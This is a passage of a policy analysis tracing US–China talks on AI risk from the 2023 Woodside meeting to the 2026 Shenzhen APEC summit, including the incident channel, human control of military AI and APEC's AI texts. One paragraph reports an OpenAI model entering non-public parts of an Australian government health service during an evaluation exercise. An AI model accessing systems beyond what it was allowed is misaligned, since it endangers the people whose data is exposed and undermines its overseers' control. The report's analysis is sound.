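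They did so thirteen days later, over dinner in Buenos Aires at the end of the G20 summit, where Trump agreed to postpone a tariff increase for 90 days while officials negotiated. The G20 leaders had managed to issue a declaration that day, partly by leaving out their usual promise to resist protectionism. The truce held after the hacking accusations of 20 December, and American and Chinese negotiators met in Beijing in January, but by May 2019 the talks had broken down and tariffs were rising again.

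## How did US–China talks on AI grow out of APEC summits?

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, California, while the other APEC leaders gathered in nearby San Francisco. They had not met for a year, and the main talks between their militaries were still suspended. A state visit would have been hard to arrange then, but the APEC summit gave Xi a reason to come to California.

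Two weeks earlier, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China had joined 26 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The two governments still had no direct talks about AI risk.

### A promise at Woodside

The White House said afterwards that the presidents had affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. China's account listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the agreed outcomes but did not limit it to risk, so the dialogue it described could include American limits on chip sales. Press reports before the summit had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, but neither government announced one.

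Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed it with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok in January 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed it in Beijing that April.

### One day in Geneva

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from several agencies, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, but his own job was managing relations with the United States.

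Before the meeting, American officials said that their technology controls were not open to negotiation and that they did not expect specific results. Afterwards, the two governments issued separate accounts and no joint text. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and had called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. The two sides set no date for another round.

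Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) connects the missing second round with Trump's return to office. That can be only part of the explanation, because Biden had eight months left in office after Geneva. When Sullivan and Wang met in Beijing that August, they discussed a second round but set no date. Geneva had left no unfinished work, such as a draft or a shared list of terms, that would have required another meeting. The American delegation also had no authority to discuss China's main complaint.

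The two governments did cooperate on AI at the United Nations that year. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, adopted in July. Neither resolution required the two governments to share information with each other.

### Lima and nuclear weapons

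Biden and Xi last met as presidents on 16 November 2024, alongside the APEC summit in Lima. Both governments announced afterwards that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both also called for developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The two accounts matched almost sentence for sentence, unlike those after Woodside and Geneva, so officials had probably agreed on the wording beforehand.

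The United States gave up nothing, since it had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022 and had been urging China and Russia to do the same. Washington gained a public commitment from China, as it had with the 2014 rules for encounters at sea. The Fudan researchers call the statement an important public consensus on the military use of AI.

The statement was also very narrow. The leaders did not define human control, so an officer who has four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation could count as controlling the decision. The statement did not cover AI that supplies the warning on which the officer acts. It contained no provision for checking compliance and assigned no officials to develop it. Biden left office two months later.

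### From Busan to Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Trump had come for APEC but flew home before the leaders' session began in Gyeongju. China listed AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation, according to Fudan University, while the American fact sheet covered tariffs, fentanyl, rare earths and farm goods. Neither government mentioned a second round of the Geneva talks.

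The two leaders said little about AI in Busan, but they agreed on a trade truce and on exchanging visits. Trump planned to go to Beijing in April 2026 and, after several delays, arrived on 13 May. The next agreement on AI came out of that visit, so the APEC meeting helped bring it about.

A week before Trump arrived, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, led on the American side by the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to the Fudan researchers' summary, the governments were looking at three dangers: the failure or loss of control of an advanced model, autonomous weapons behaving in unintended ways, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using models that anyone can download.

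None of these topics appeared in the main summaries of the visit. The White House fact sheet covered trade, aircraft, beef, rare earths and Iran. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang answered seven questions and listed eight fields for closer exchange, from military relations to tourism, without mentioning AI. Four days later, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in reply to a question that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

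Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. AI did not fit neatly into either account. Bessent was more willing to discuss it on television, where he said there would probably be no AI talks if China were ahead. He also said the United States would put its own practices and values into the safeguards and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese officials, who want the UN to take the lead, were unlikely to accept that description of the talks.

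### The trade negotiators take up AI

On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who had led their countries' trade negotiations, discussed AI during an eighth round of economic consultations in the United States. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That was accurate for this mechanism, but it did not count the earlier talks in Geneva. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump.

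Neither side said much about what the delegations discussed. Xinhua called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), and Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). According to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), Bessent had focused on setting up a line for warnings about serious incidents.

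Xi then made a state visit to Washington. At the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant because he wanted to keep the American lead. Within two days of the meeting, the two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

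### Two versions of the September agreement

The American and Chinese announcements are similar enough to have come from one negotiated draft. The White House said the two countries had established the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces these passages. In the Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the forum is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", its subject and the incidents are described as "AI" rather than "SI", and the next exchange is to take place "in November 2026".

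CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's announcement kept "AI", a name Trump dislikes because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far outperform people at almost everything, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved was not advanced enough to count. Nobody has suggested that either side intends this, but a technical annex would need to make clear which models are covered.

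The dates also differ slightly, since an exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments called the exchange the "next" one, treating the September talks as the first.

Two days after the Chinese announcement, a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue was closer to the American model and marked a change in China's position. He replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that talks with Washington were also an important path, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In Geneva, China had held the same view of the UN's role.

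### What Bessent promised on 10 November

Bessent set out the most detailed agenda for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the following week's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

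An exchange of testing practice would be technical confidence-building in the strict sense, and neither government had publicly promised one before. The promise was still one-sided. Bessent spoke of what Washington expected, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority as subjects. Sharing "best practices" could also reveal very little, because American developers already publish long accounts of how they test their models, and the delegations could simply exchange papers that both had already read.

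Bessent devoted much of the speech to trade. He said the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", and described a new Board of Trade that had identified $30 billion of goods on each side for better tariff treatment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He called it historic that the leaders were meeting so often. They had met in Beijing in May and Washington in September, and would meet again in Shenzhen and then in Miami.

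### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Published accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI in Shenzhen on 19 November differ. China's official account, by Xiong, attributes the call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" to Xi alone and does not indicate that Trump agreed. The only agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for what the two governments call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and it does not specify whether that plan will cover AI.

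Trump gave a second version, in which he and Xi had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed, but he offered no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gave the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and reported that the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Agreeing to guardrails is compatible with Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI if he wants an understanding with China alone.

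The third version came from Bessent, who had been in Shenzhen. On 20 November he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him describing the rule in three slightly different ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

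The first rule would cover an air-defence system that fires at an incoming drone faster than an operator can react. The other two would apparently not cover such systems, depending on what counts as "major". None of the three defines involvement, and a commander who approves an operation planned and run by software would be involved in it. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons but used the stronger word "control".

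No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent may still be right despite the silence. Both governments also left AI out of their main summaries of the Beijing summit, even though they had agreed to talk. But in May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that agreement within four days, whereas no Chinese official appears to have confirmed Bessent's account in the two weeks after Shenzhen. Xi's general phrase about human control is consistent with the account, and he may well have said something similar about weapons in private. For now, the account is an American official's description of a private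 conversation, and China has accepted no public wording that Washington could hold it to.

### Did the promised November session take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI Dialogue in October or November. According to EconoTimes, the two governments had not given a date for one by 17 November, the day before the APEC leaders' meeting began. Reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents' meeting but no parallel talks between AI officials.

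The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent's speech supports this reading, since he said the meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, both governments kept their promise, but only by counting a few sentences in a one-hour conversation that also covered trade and Taiwan. Officials may also have met quietly around the summit, as trade delegations often do, or the session may have been delayed. The public record doesn't show which happened.

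The leaders could hardly have done the work Bessent described. Comparing how two countries test a model before release takes specialists, documents and probably several days. If Shenzhen was the whole November exchange, that comparison has not begun.

### An alert line with no published trigger

The two governments have said even less about the incident channel. On 10 November, Bessent said the countries had agreed to establish a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents involving their models, but they have not announced that it is working. According to EconoTimes, public materials do not specify who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz had noted in September that it was unclear what would trigger the channel's use.

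Commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The original was a teleprinter link, created by a June 1963 memorandum whose annex specified the cable route, a back-up radio circuit and the equipment each side would supply. A closer parallel is a September 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement specified what had to be reported, which no public document does for the AI channel. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two governments also lack a common idea of how to respond to a warning.

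A recent case shows how hard it is to set the threshold. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached records about individual patients. Nobody in China was affected. Under Bessent's description, the American government might still have had to report the event to Beijing if it was "serious", but he did not say whether damage, the type of target or the model's behaviour would make it so.

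A government can also share only what it knows. Companies run the most advanced models, and they usually discover an escape or intrusion before any official does. A useful channel would need domestic rules requiring companies to report quickly, and an official with the authority to call the other capital before the facts were complete. Even then, the other side would have to answer, and China's defence minister refused to do so during the balloon crisis of 2023.

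### Summits, state visits and officials' meetings

From 2023 to early December 2026, AI came up at six meetings between the US and Chinese presidents, four alongside APEC summits and two during state visits. Officials also held two rounds of talks outside any forum.

| Date | Meeting | Occasion | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside | APEC | Promise of government talks |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials' talks | One round, with separate accounts and no second date |
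| November 2024 | Lima | APEC | Matching statements on human control over nuclear use |
| October 2025 | Busan | APEC | China listed AI as an area for cooperation |
| May 2026 | Beijing | State visit | Agreement to hold a government dialogue |
| September 2026 | Bessent and He | Trade consultations | AI discussed alongside trade |
| September 2026 | Washington | State visit | AI Dialogue and incident channel |
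| November 2026 | Shenzhen | APEC | "Joint guardrails" and human control, in separate accounts |

The APEC meetings produced the first promise of talks and both understandings about human control, while the two state visits produced the agreement to resume talks and the bodies meant to carry it out. This may be partly because a state visit takes months to plan, which gives ministries time to settle new arrangements, whereas a meeting beside a summit often lasts an hour or two and suits a short statement of principle. The pattern is weak, since it rests on only six meetings under two very different American presidents.

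APEC mattered most at Woodside. By 2026 the two presidents were visiting each other's capitals, and they would probably have set up the AI Dialogue without the Shenzhen summit. The summit still gave them a date to aim for, and they chose to hold the next exchange in November, when Trump would be in China anyway.

At the Beijing summit, the two governments also agreed to support each other as hosts of the APEC and G20 meetings, which gave both leaders further reasons to travel at the end of the year. The Fudan researchers wrote that month that contact at those two meetings would largely determine whether the political agreement turned into working mechanisms. Judging by Shenzhen, the agreement has not yet done so.

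### What it means that finance and trade officials lead

Diplomats and technology officials ran the Geneva talks. Since 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He, who is responsible for the economy, have led them. The Fudan researchers attribute the change to the trade teams' frequent and fairly stable contact after many rounds of consultations. This contact is an advantage because Bessent and He must keep meeting about tariffs and can add AI to any agenda, whereas the Geneva dialogue had no other business to bring its members back together. They also have direct access to their presidents.

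Bessent has his own reason to care about AI risk. In May, according to The Daily Signal, he said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix software weaknesses that powerful new models could find, and that the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Finance officials know well what a cyberattack on a payments system would do, and China's banks are exposed to the same kind of attack.

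But Bessent controls little of what an exchange on AI safety would require. In the same interview he said that the Commerce Department decided on licences for Nvidia's H200 chip and that he knew nothing about those decisions. The Treasury does not command weapons either, yet the only detailed account of the military understanding comes from Bessent. Chinese and American defence officials would have to turn that understanding into orders, and neither government has said that they take part in the dialogue. The published accounts of the September talks focus on Bessent and He, so it is also unclear how many AI specialists attended.

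Responsibility is also divided in China. The commerce ministry said in September that it would stay in touch with Washington through the economic and trade mechanism, while the foreign ministry refers to an intergovernmental channel on AI. This may be ordinary bureaucratic overlap, but it leaves an American official with a technical question unsure which ministry to contact.

The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to trade quarrels. The tariff truce expires in January 2027. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that in a video call in early November, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, pressed He over farm purchases and rare earths, and China complained about American economic restrictions. If the truce collapses, the people arguing about tariffs will also be deciding whether to hold a session on AI. Trade officials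 would reply that this arrangement gives both sides more to lose by walking out. The promise on commercial hacking is a discouraging precedent, though it may have been failing before the tariffs.

Some American critics expect little from any version of the talks. According to the Fudan researchers, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, has argued that US–China technology dialogues have long involved much process and little substance. The exchanges of 2023 to 2026 give that argument considerable support, since neither government is known to have given the other a test result, a technical definition or a report of an accident. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although distrust may get in the way.

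### Miami in December

The leaders' next chance is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, which Trump is hosting at Doral, near Miami. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026).

The G20 agenda offers little on AI risk. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, Patrick (2026) reported in July that the United States was cutting back the programme and that people involved saw the summit largely as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. South Africa, a founding member, will be absent because Washington has left it out (Menéndez, *G20 en Doral*). *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a preview volume from Global Governance Media, lists economic growth, affordable energy and innovation as the themes, with innovation described as "supporting super intelligence" and digital technology that benefits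 everyone.

Neither government appears to have scheduled a session of the AI Dialogue for Miami. Bessent and He could still use the days before the summit to name the few officials who will answer the incident line, which would not require an agreement on testing. They also have to decide what happens to the tariff truce, which expires the month after the summit.

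## What do APEC's own AI texts and meetings say about risk?

While Trump and Xi discussed AI in private, officials from all 21 APEC economies agreed on five joint texts about it between November 2025 and November 2026, the last four with China as host. If one of these texts had included an agreed description of a dangerous AI failure, US and Chinese officials could have used it to decide when to call each other on the new incident channel. But the texts are mostly about spreading AI, and their few passages on risk became vaguer between July and November 2026.

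### The initiative of 2025

APEC leaders adopted the APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative at their summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. The initiative covers 2026 to 2030 and has three objectives (APEC, 2025). The first is economic growth from AI innovation and from "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all". The second is for every economy to take part, with training and other help for those that are behind. The third is to encourage the development and use of AI through efficient energy technology and investment in infrastructure such as data centres and power grids.

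The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the initiative. In the closest passage, headed "Secure and Reliable Adoption", the leaders promise to keep improving the security, trustworthiness and reliability of AI, but they tie this promise to policies on the workforce, education and training. Such policies may help a company's staff use a model sensibly, but they don't affect whether the model does what its makers intended. Of the three kinds of risk in the International AI Safety Report, the initiative covers only systemic effects, and within those only helping workers adapt.

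The initiative encourages each economy to voluntarily review its "AI readiness and impact". Impact could include accidents or job losses, but the stated purpose is to help each economy understand its progress in developing and adopting AI and choose its priorities. Members don't have to publish their reviews or let other members examine them.

Two of APEC's standing groups, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group, check progress at a joint meeting every year, with a final review in 2030. The steering group includes the results in its annual report to senior officials. The officials share information about activities, so a government could report full success without knowing whether any AI system on its territory had caused harm. Still, the yearly meeting is useful because Ravenhill complained that APEC projects depended on the enthusiasm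 of each year's host, and this one will bring both groups back to the subject under five different hosts.

The leaders also acknowledged members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies". This clause let the United States, which opposes international regulation of AI, and China, which makes companies register many AI services with its internet regulator, accept the same document. *APEC leaders for shared trade benefits* (2025), a Reuters report in Business Recorder, noted that there was no mention of AI regulations. Trump was absent, but analysts quoted in the report saw Washington's views in the leaders' main declaration, which dropped the previous year's references to the WTO.

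### Chengdu, July 2026

APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu, China, on 23 July 2026, in a meeting chaired by China's industry and information technology minister, Li Lecheng. In the Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026), they repeated the clause about different approaches almost word for word. The leaders had not named any dangers in the initiative, but the ministers listed data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI, and asked members to exchange information and best practices on dealing with them.

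The ministers wrote most about scams, over which they expressed "deep concern". Member economies can easily agree that scams are a danger, because scams harm people in all of them and no government openly runs them. The list covers misuse by criminals, as Xiao's proposals for US–China talks do. The ministers did not mention AI systems that fail or act against their operators' intentions.

The ministers also addressed open-source models, which anyone can download. They encouraged members to support those with "strong security assurance through development and deployment", while respecting data protection and intellectual property. Chinese companies are among the leading publishers of such models, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using them were among the dangers that Washington and Beijing considered for their own talks in May. Nobody has defined "strong security assurance". If APEC's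 specialists worked out which tests it requires, they would have a shared safety standard, and they could check models against it without access to company secrets because the models are public. Li's summary of the meeting was about communications and computing infrastructure and help for smaller companies, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026).

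The next day China hosted a High-Level Forum on AI in the same city. Its statement, also published by APEC (2026), begins with a section on promoting "the secure development and deployment of AI". In that section, members encouraged development that "prioritizes security" and discussed reliable infrastructure and the movement of data across borders, but not testing models before release. Later they encouraged one another to "consider policies that address risks", which does not commit any government to adopting such policies.

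The choice of "secure" over "safe" may be significant. APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that Zhuang Rongwen, the head of China's internet regulator, opened the forum by calling for AI that is "open, safe and people-centered". In English, "secure" usually means protected against attackers, while "safe" also covers accidents. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both ideas, so Chinese delegates lost nothing when the English text used only "secure". The American and British governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. The English wording therefore suits Washington and moves attention away from malfunction.

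Officials, business people and academics at the forum asked AI developers to be more transparent and governments to adopt compatible rules, but the statement contains neither request. Its most useful commitment is to hold policy dialogues on AI during the steering group's plenary meetings, covering innovation, adoption, access and "other emerging issues". A delegation could raise loss of control under that last phrase without asking to change APEC's mandate.

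### A declaration that became an "Outlook"

Before the Shenzhen summit, Chinese officials sounded confident. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said Beijing hoped for a "Shenzhen Declaration" with practical results on AI and other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders' Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026). On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, told reporters that members had discussed "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI" and reached an important consensus on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The day before Chen spoke, the United States had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

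Two days later the leaders adopted a joint text called the "2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook". The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao noted that APEC leaders normally issue a "declaration" and that officials had not explained the change (*APEC联合宣言一改惯例改称《展望》 重申维护供应链韧性*, 2026). It also cited a report by Japan's Nikkei that APEC's website had first listed the Outlook among past leaders' declarations and then removed it.

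One possible reason is that some member objected to the weightier title. Officials' silence and the change to the website fit this explanation. But the name may only be branding. Xinhua first reported that the leaders had unanimously adopted a declaration that put forward a "Shenzhen Outlook", which could mean the phrase was a slogan inside an ordinary declaration. When China last hosted, in 2014, the leaders' declaration was titled "Beijing Agenda". APEC (2026) later titled its web page for the Shenzhen text "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration". The evidence does not show which explanation is right, and the practical difference is small because no APEC declaration is binding.

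The declaration's contents are more useful for understanding what members could accept. For the second year in a row, the leaders mentioned neither the WTO nor the multilateral trading system, according to Jiji Press' *APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* (2026). They did not mention rare earths either, although Chinese export limits had disrupted many members' industries. Zhiqun Zhu, in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit* (2026), wrote that the summit had "more pomp and circumstance than substance". Singh's *Shenzhen APEC* (2026) reports that China counted 50 outcomes from its year as host, and calls the summit a success for the host but not a breakthrough.

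### How "AI" dropped out of the Shenzhen texts

In August, APEC's members were preparing a document for their leaders "on digital economy and AI", according to an article by Luo and Miailhe (2026) for the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council. On the eve of the summit, China was still seeking support for a statement that paired safe and trusted AI with its wider use in health care, education and energy, according to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026).

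The leaders adopted a statement about using "digital and emerging technologies" to create jobs and prosperity. AI appears in the text only in the name of the 2025 initiative (APEC, 2026). The same is true of the sections on trade, connectivity and innovation in the English version of the Outlook (APEC, 2026). Elsewhere the leaders wrote "digital and emerging technologies", often in sentences that closely follow earlier APEC texts.

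| Earlier wording | Wording adopted in Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| "deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" (Chengdu Statement) | "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes" (Outlook) |
| "digital and AI transformation" (Chengdu Statement) | "digital and emerging technologies transformation" (Outlook) |
| "digital and AI literacy" (2025 initiative) | "digital and emerging technologies literacy" (technology statement) |
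| "the AI transition" (2025 initiative) | "the digital and emerging technologies transition" (technology statement) |

Clumsy phrases such as "digital and emerging technologies literacy" suggest that drafters started from sentences about AI and replaced the term. No published source explains why, but the most likely reason is that Washington and Beijing disagreed over whether to write "super intelligence" or "AI". "Digital and emerging technologies" let the other 19 members avoid choosing between the two terms. The timing fits this explanation, since July's Chengdu texts mention AI freely and members agreed them before the dispute became public.

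The name alone does not explain why the wording on safety disappeared too. The technology statement keeps health care, education and energy as places to use new technology, but omits the safe and trusted development that China had reportedly wanted beside them. The only safety it mentions is occupational safety. Trump's opposition to "globalist" regulation, which he repeated to the other leaders that day, would explain the omission, but the negotiations were private and another government may have objected first.

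The Outlook's warning is also weaker than the one the ministers gave in Chengdu. The ministers acknowledged "risks" and called on members to exchange information about them. In the Outlook, the leaders wrote of "potential risks" and, in the matching passage, only encouraged economies to address them.

The vaguer term, "digital and emerging technologies", would cause trouble if APEC tried to do more, because it could include payment apps, drones and washing machine software. An agreement to report serious failures of such technologies would cover so many faults that no government could comply with it. The leaders also gave the technology statement to the Human Resources Development Working Group, which works on jobs and training and whose officials have no reason to know how to test an advanced model.

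### What the G20 had already agreed

Consensus rules alone do not explain the weakness of these texts, because the G20 also works by consensus and has adopted more direct language on AI risk. In June 2019, the G20's trade and digital ministers, meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, adopted AI principles drawn from a recommendation the OECD had approved a month earlier. Under the principle that covers malfunction, AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. Developers and operators should also manage risks throughout a system's life.

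The United States accepted these principles during Trump's first term. China also accepted them, although it is not an OECD member and had no vote on the original text. Nine of APEC's 21 economies belong to the G20, so nearly half of the economies that adopted the 2025 initiative, which does not mention risk, had accepted the safety principle six years earlier. The G20's leaders reaffirmed it in New Delhi in 2023, when they promised an approach that favoured innovation while taking account of risks.

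The principles have had little visible effect on US or Chinese behaviour. They are not binding and define no test, and the G20 has no procedure for checking whether members follow them. Governments also agreed on them before chatbots were in wide use and before Washington began restricting China's access to advanced chips. The two governments would probably find the same wording harder to accept now, and the United States, which hosts the G20 in 2026, has cut back that year's programme.

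American and Chinese officials therefore have a safety principle that both governments have already endorsed. They could bring it to the AI Dialogue without any action by APEC.

### Whose model of governance?

Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in his closing remarks at Gyeongju. Chinese premier Li Qiang had announced the idea in Shanghai three months earlier, and China wants to base the organization there. Li Xing, a professor at the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies, told Reuters that China was "clearly taking advantage of Trump's absence" to win over countries worried about the American retreat, according to Business Recorder.

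Many governments suspect that a host uses its year in the chair to promote its own approach to AI governance, and China gave them some reason to. China Daily (2025) carried a prediction that China would help shape international technical standards, including those for AI governance. At the first officials' meeting of its host year, in December 2025, China arranged visits to the drone maker DJI and the internet company Tencent, according to the National Center for APEC. South Korea had acted similarly as host the year before. President Lee Jae Myung promoted a vision he called "AI for All", according to Manila Bulletin's *APEC leaders launch AI for all vision, adopt Gyeongju Declaration* (2025), and announced an Asia-Pacific AI Center.

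The United States can do the same without hosting APEC. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan aims to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Bessent's remark that Washington would roll out its safeguards to the world is part of the same policy.

APEC's consensus rule is the best reply to the suspicion. Xi's proposed organisation does not appear in the two Chengdu statements or the Shenzhen technology statement, although Chinese officials chaired the meetings that produced them. China apparently could not keep even the words "safe and trusted" in a text at its own summit. In 2025 the leaders acknowledged South Korea's new centre, but noted in the same sentence that Korea would pay for it and run it independently. This gave Seoul some prestige without any cost or commitment for the other members.

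As host, China has more freedom to make offers that don't need other members' consent. It promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, and at the Chengdu forum it announced a centre in Shenzhen for cooperation on cross-border data flows. Wei Wei, an official at the industry ministry, said China would work with APEC economies on technical standards, risk monitoring and emergency response, according to the Belt and Road Portal. These offers could lead officials elsewhere to adopt Chinese procedures for detecting and handling AI failures, even without an APEC text.

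The suspicion also makes work on risk harder. An American official who sees every Chinese safety proposal as a step towards the new organisation will want to weaken those proposals, whatever their merits. Chinese officials have the same reason to distrust American safeguards.

### The exercise in Dalian

APEC's most detailed discussion of AI accidents took place outside its official meetings. On 24 August 2026, alongside a senior officials' meeting in Dalian, China, the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) ran a tabletop exercise with help from AI Safety Asia, a non-governmental organisation. In such exercises, participants talk through a simulated crisis. Luo and Miailhe, who represent PECC's Chinese and French Pacific committees, believe it was the first of its kind at such a meeting. About forty people from government, business, universities and think tanks in a dozen economies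 took part. Luo and Miailhe do not name the economies, so it is unclear whether Americans and Chinese worked on the problem together.

The participants played "regional experts" dealing with an AI-related disruption to shipping and trade. The organisers invented the case, named no AI company and required no technical knowledge. Participants worked in two taskforces over three rounds, making decisions, briefing senior officials and recommending ways to prepare for real incidents. In every round, each person separately recorded how worried they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause.

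Participants' worry and the damage they expected rose sharply from the second round, but their understanding stayed low until late in the exercise. Luo and Miailhe conclude that an alert system that waits for a confirmed cause will act too late. Participants had no accepted way to recognise or classify an AI incident. Cooperation was slow and improvised because there was no agreed channel between economies.

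The AI systems in the scenario were making ordinary attempts to be efficient, as their operators wanted, and the disruption came from how the systems affected one another. This kind of failure does not appear in any official APEC text on AI. Because it is hard to blame on any one government, rivals could find it easier to discuss than an escaped model.

The organisers wrote the absence of malice into the scenario, so it is not a finding. They also controlled when participants received clues about the cause, which probably explains part of the gap between worry and understanding. Luo and Miailhe give no figures from the individual records, and the sample was small, with forty people taking part in one afternoon. The lack of an agreed channel is firmer evidence because it is a fact about the region, not the scenario.

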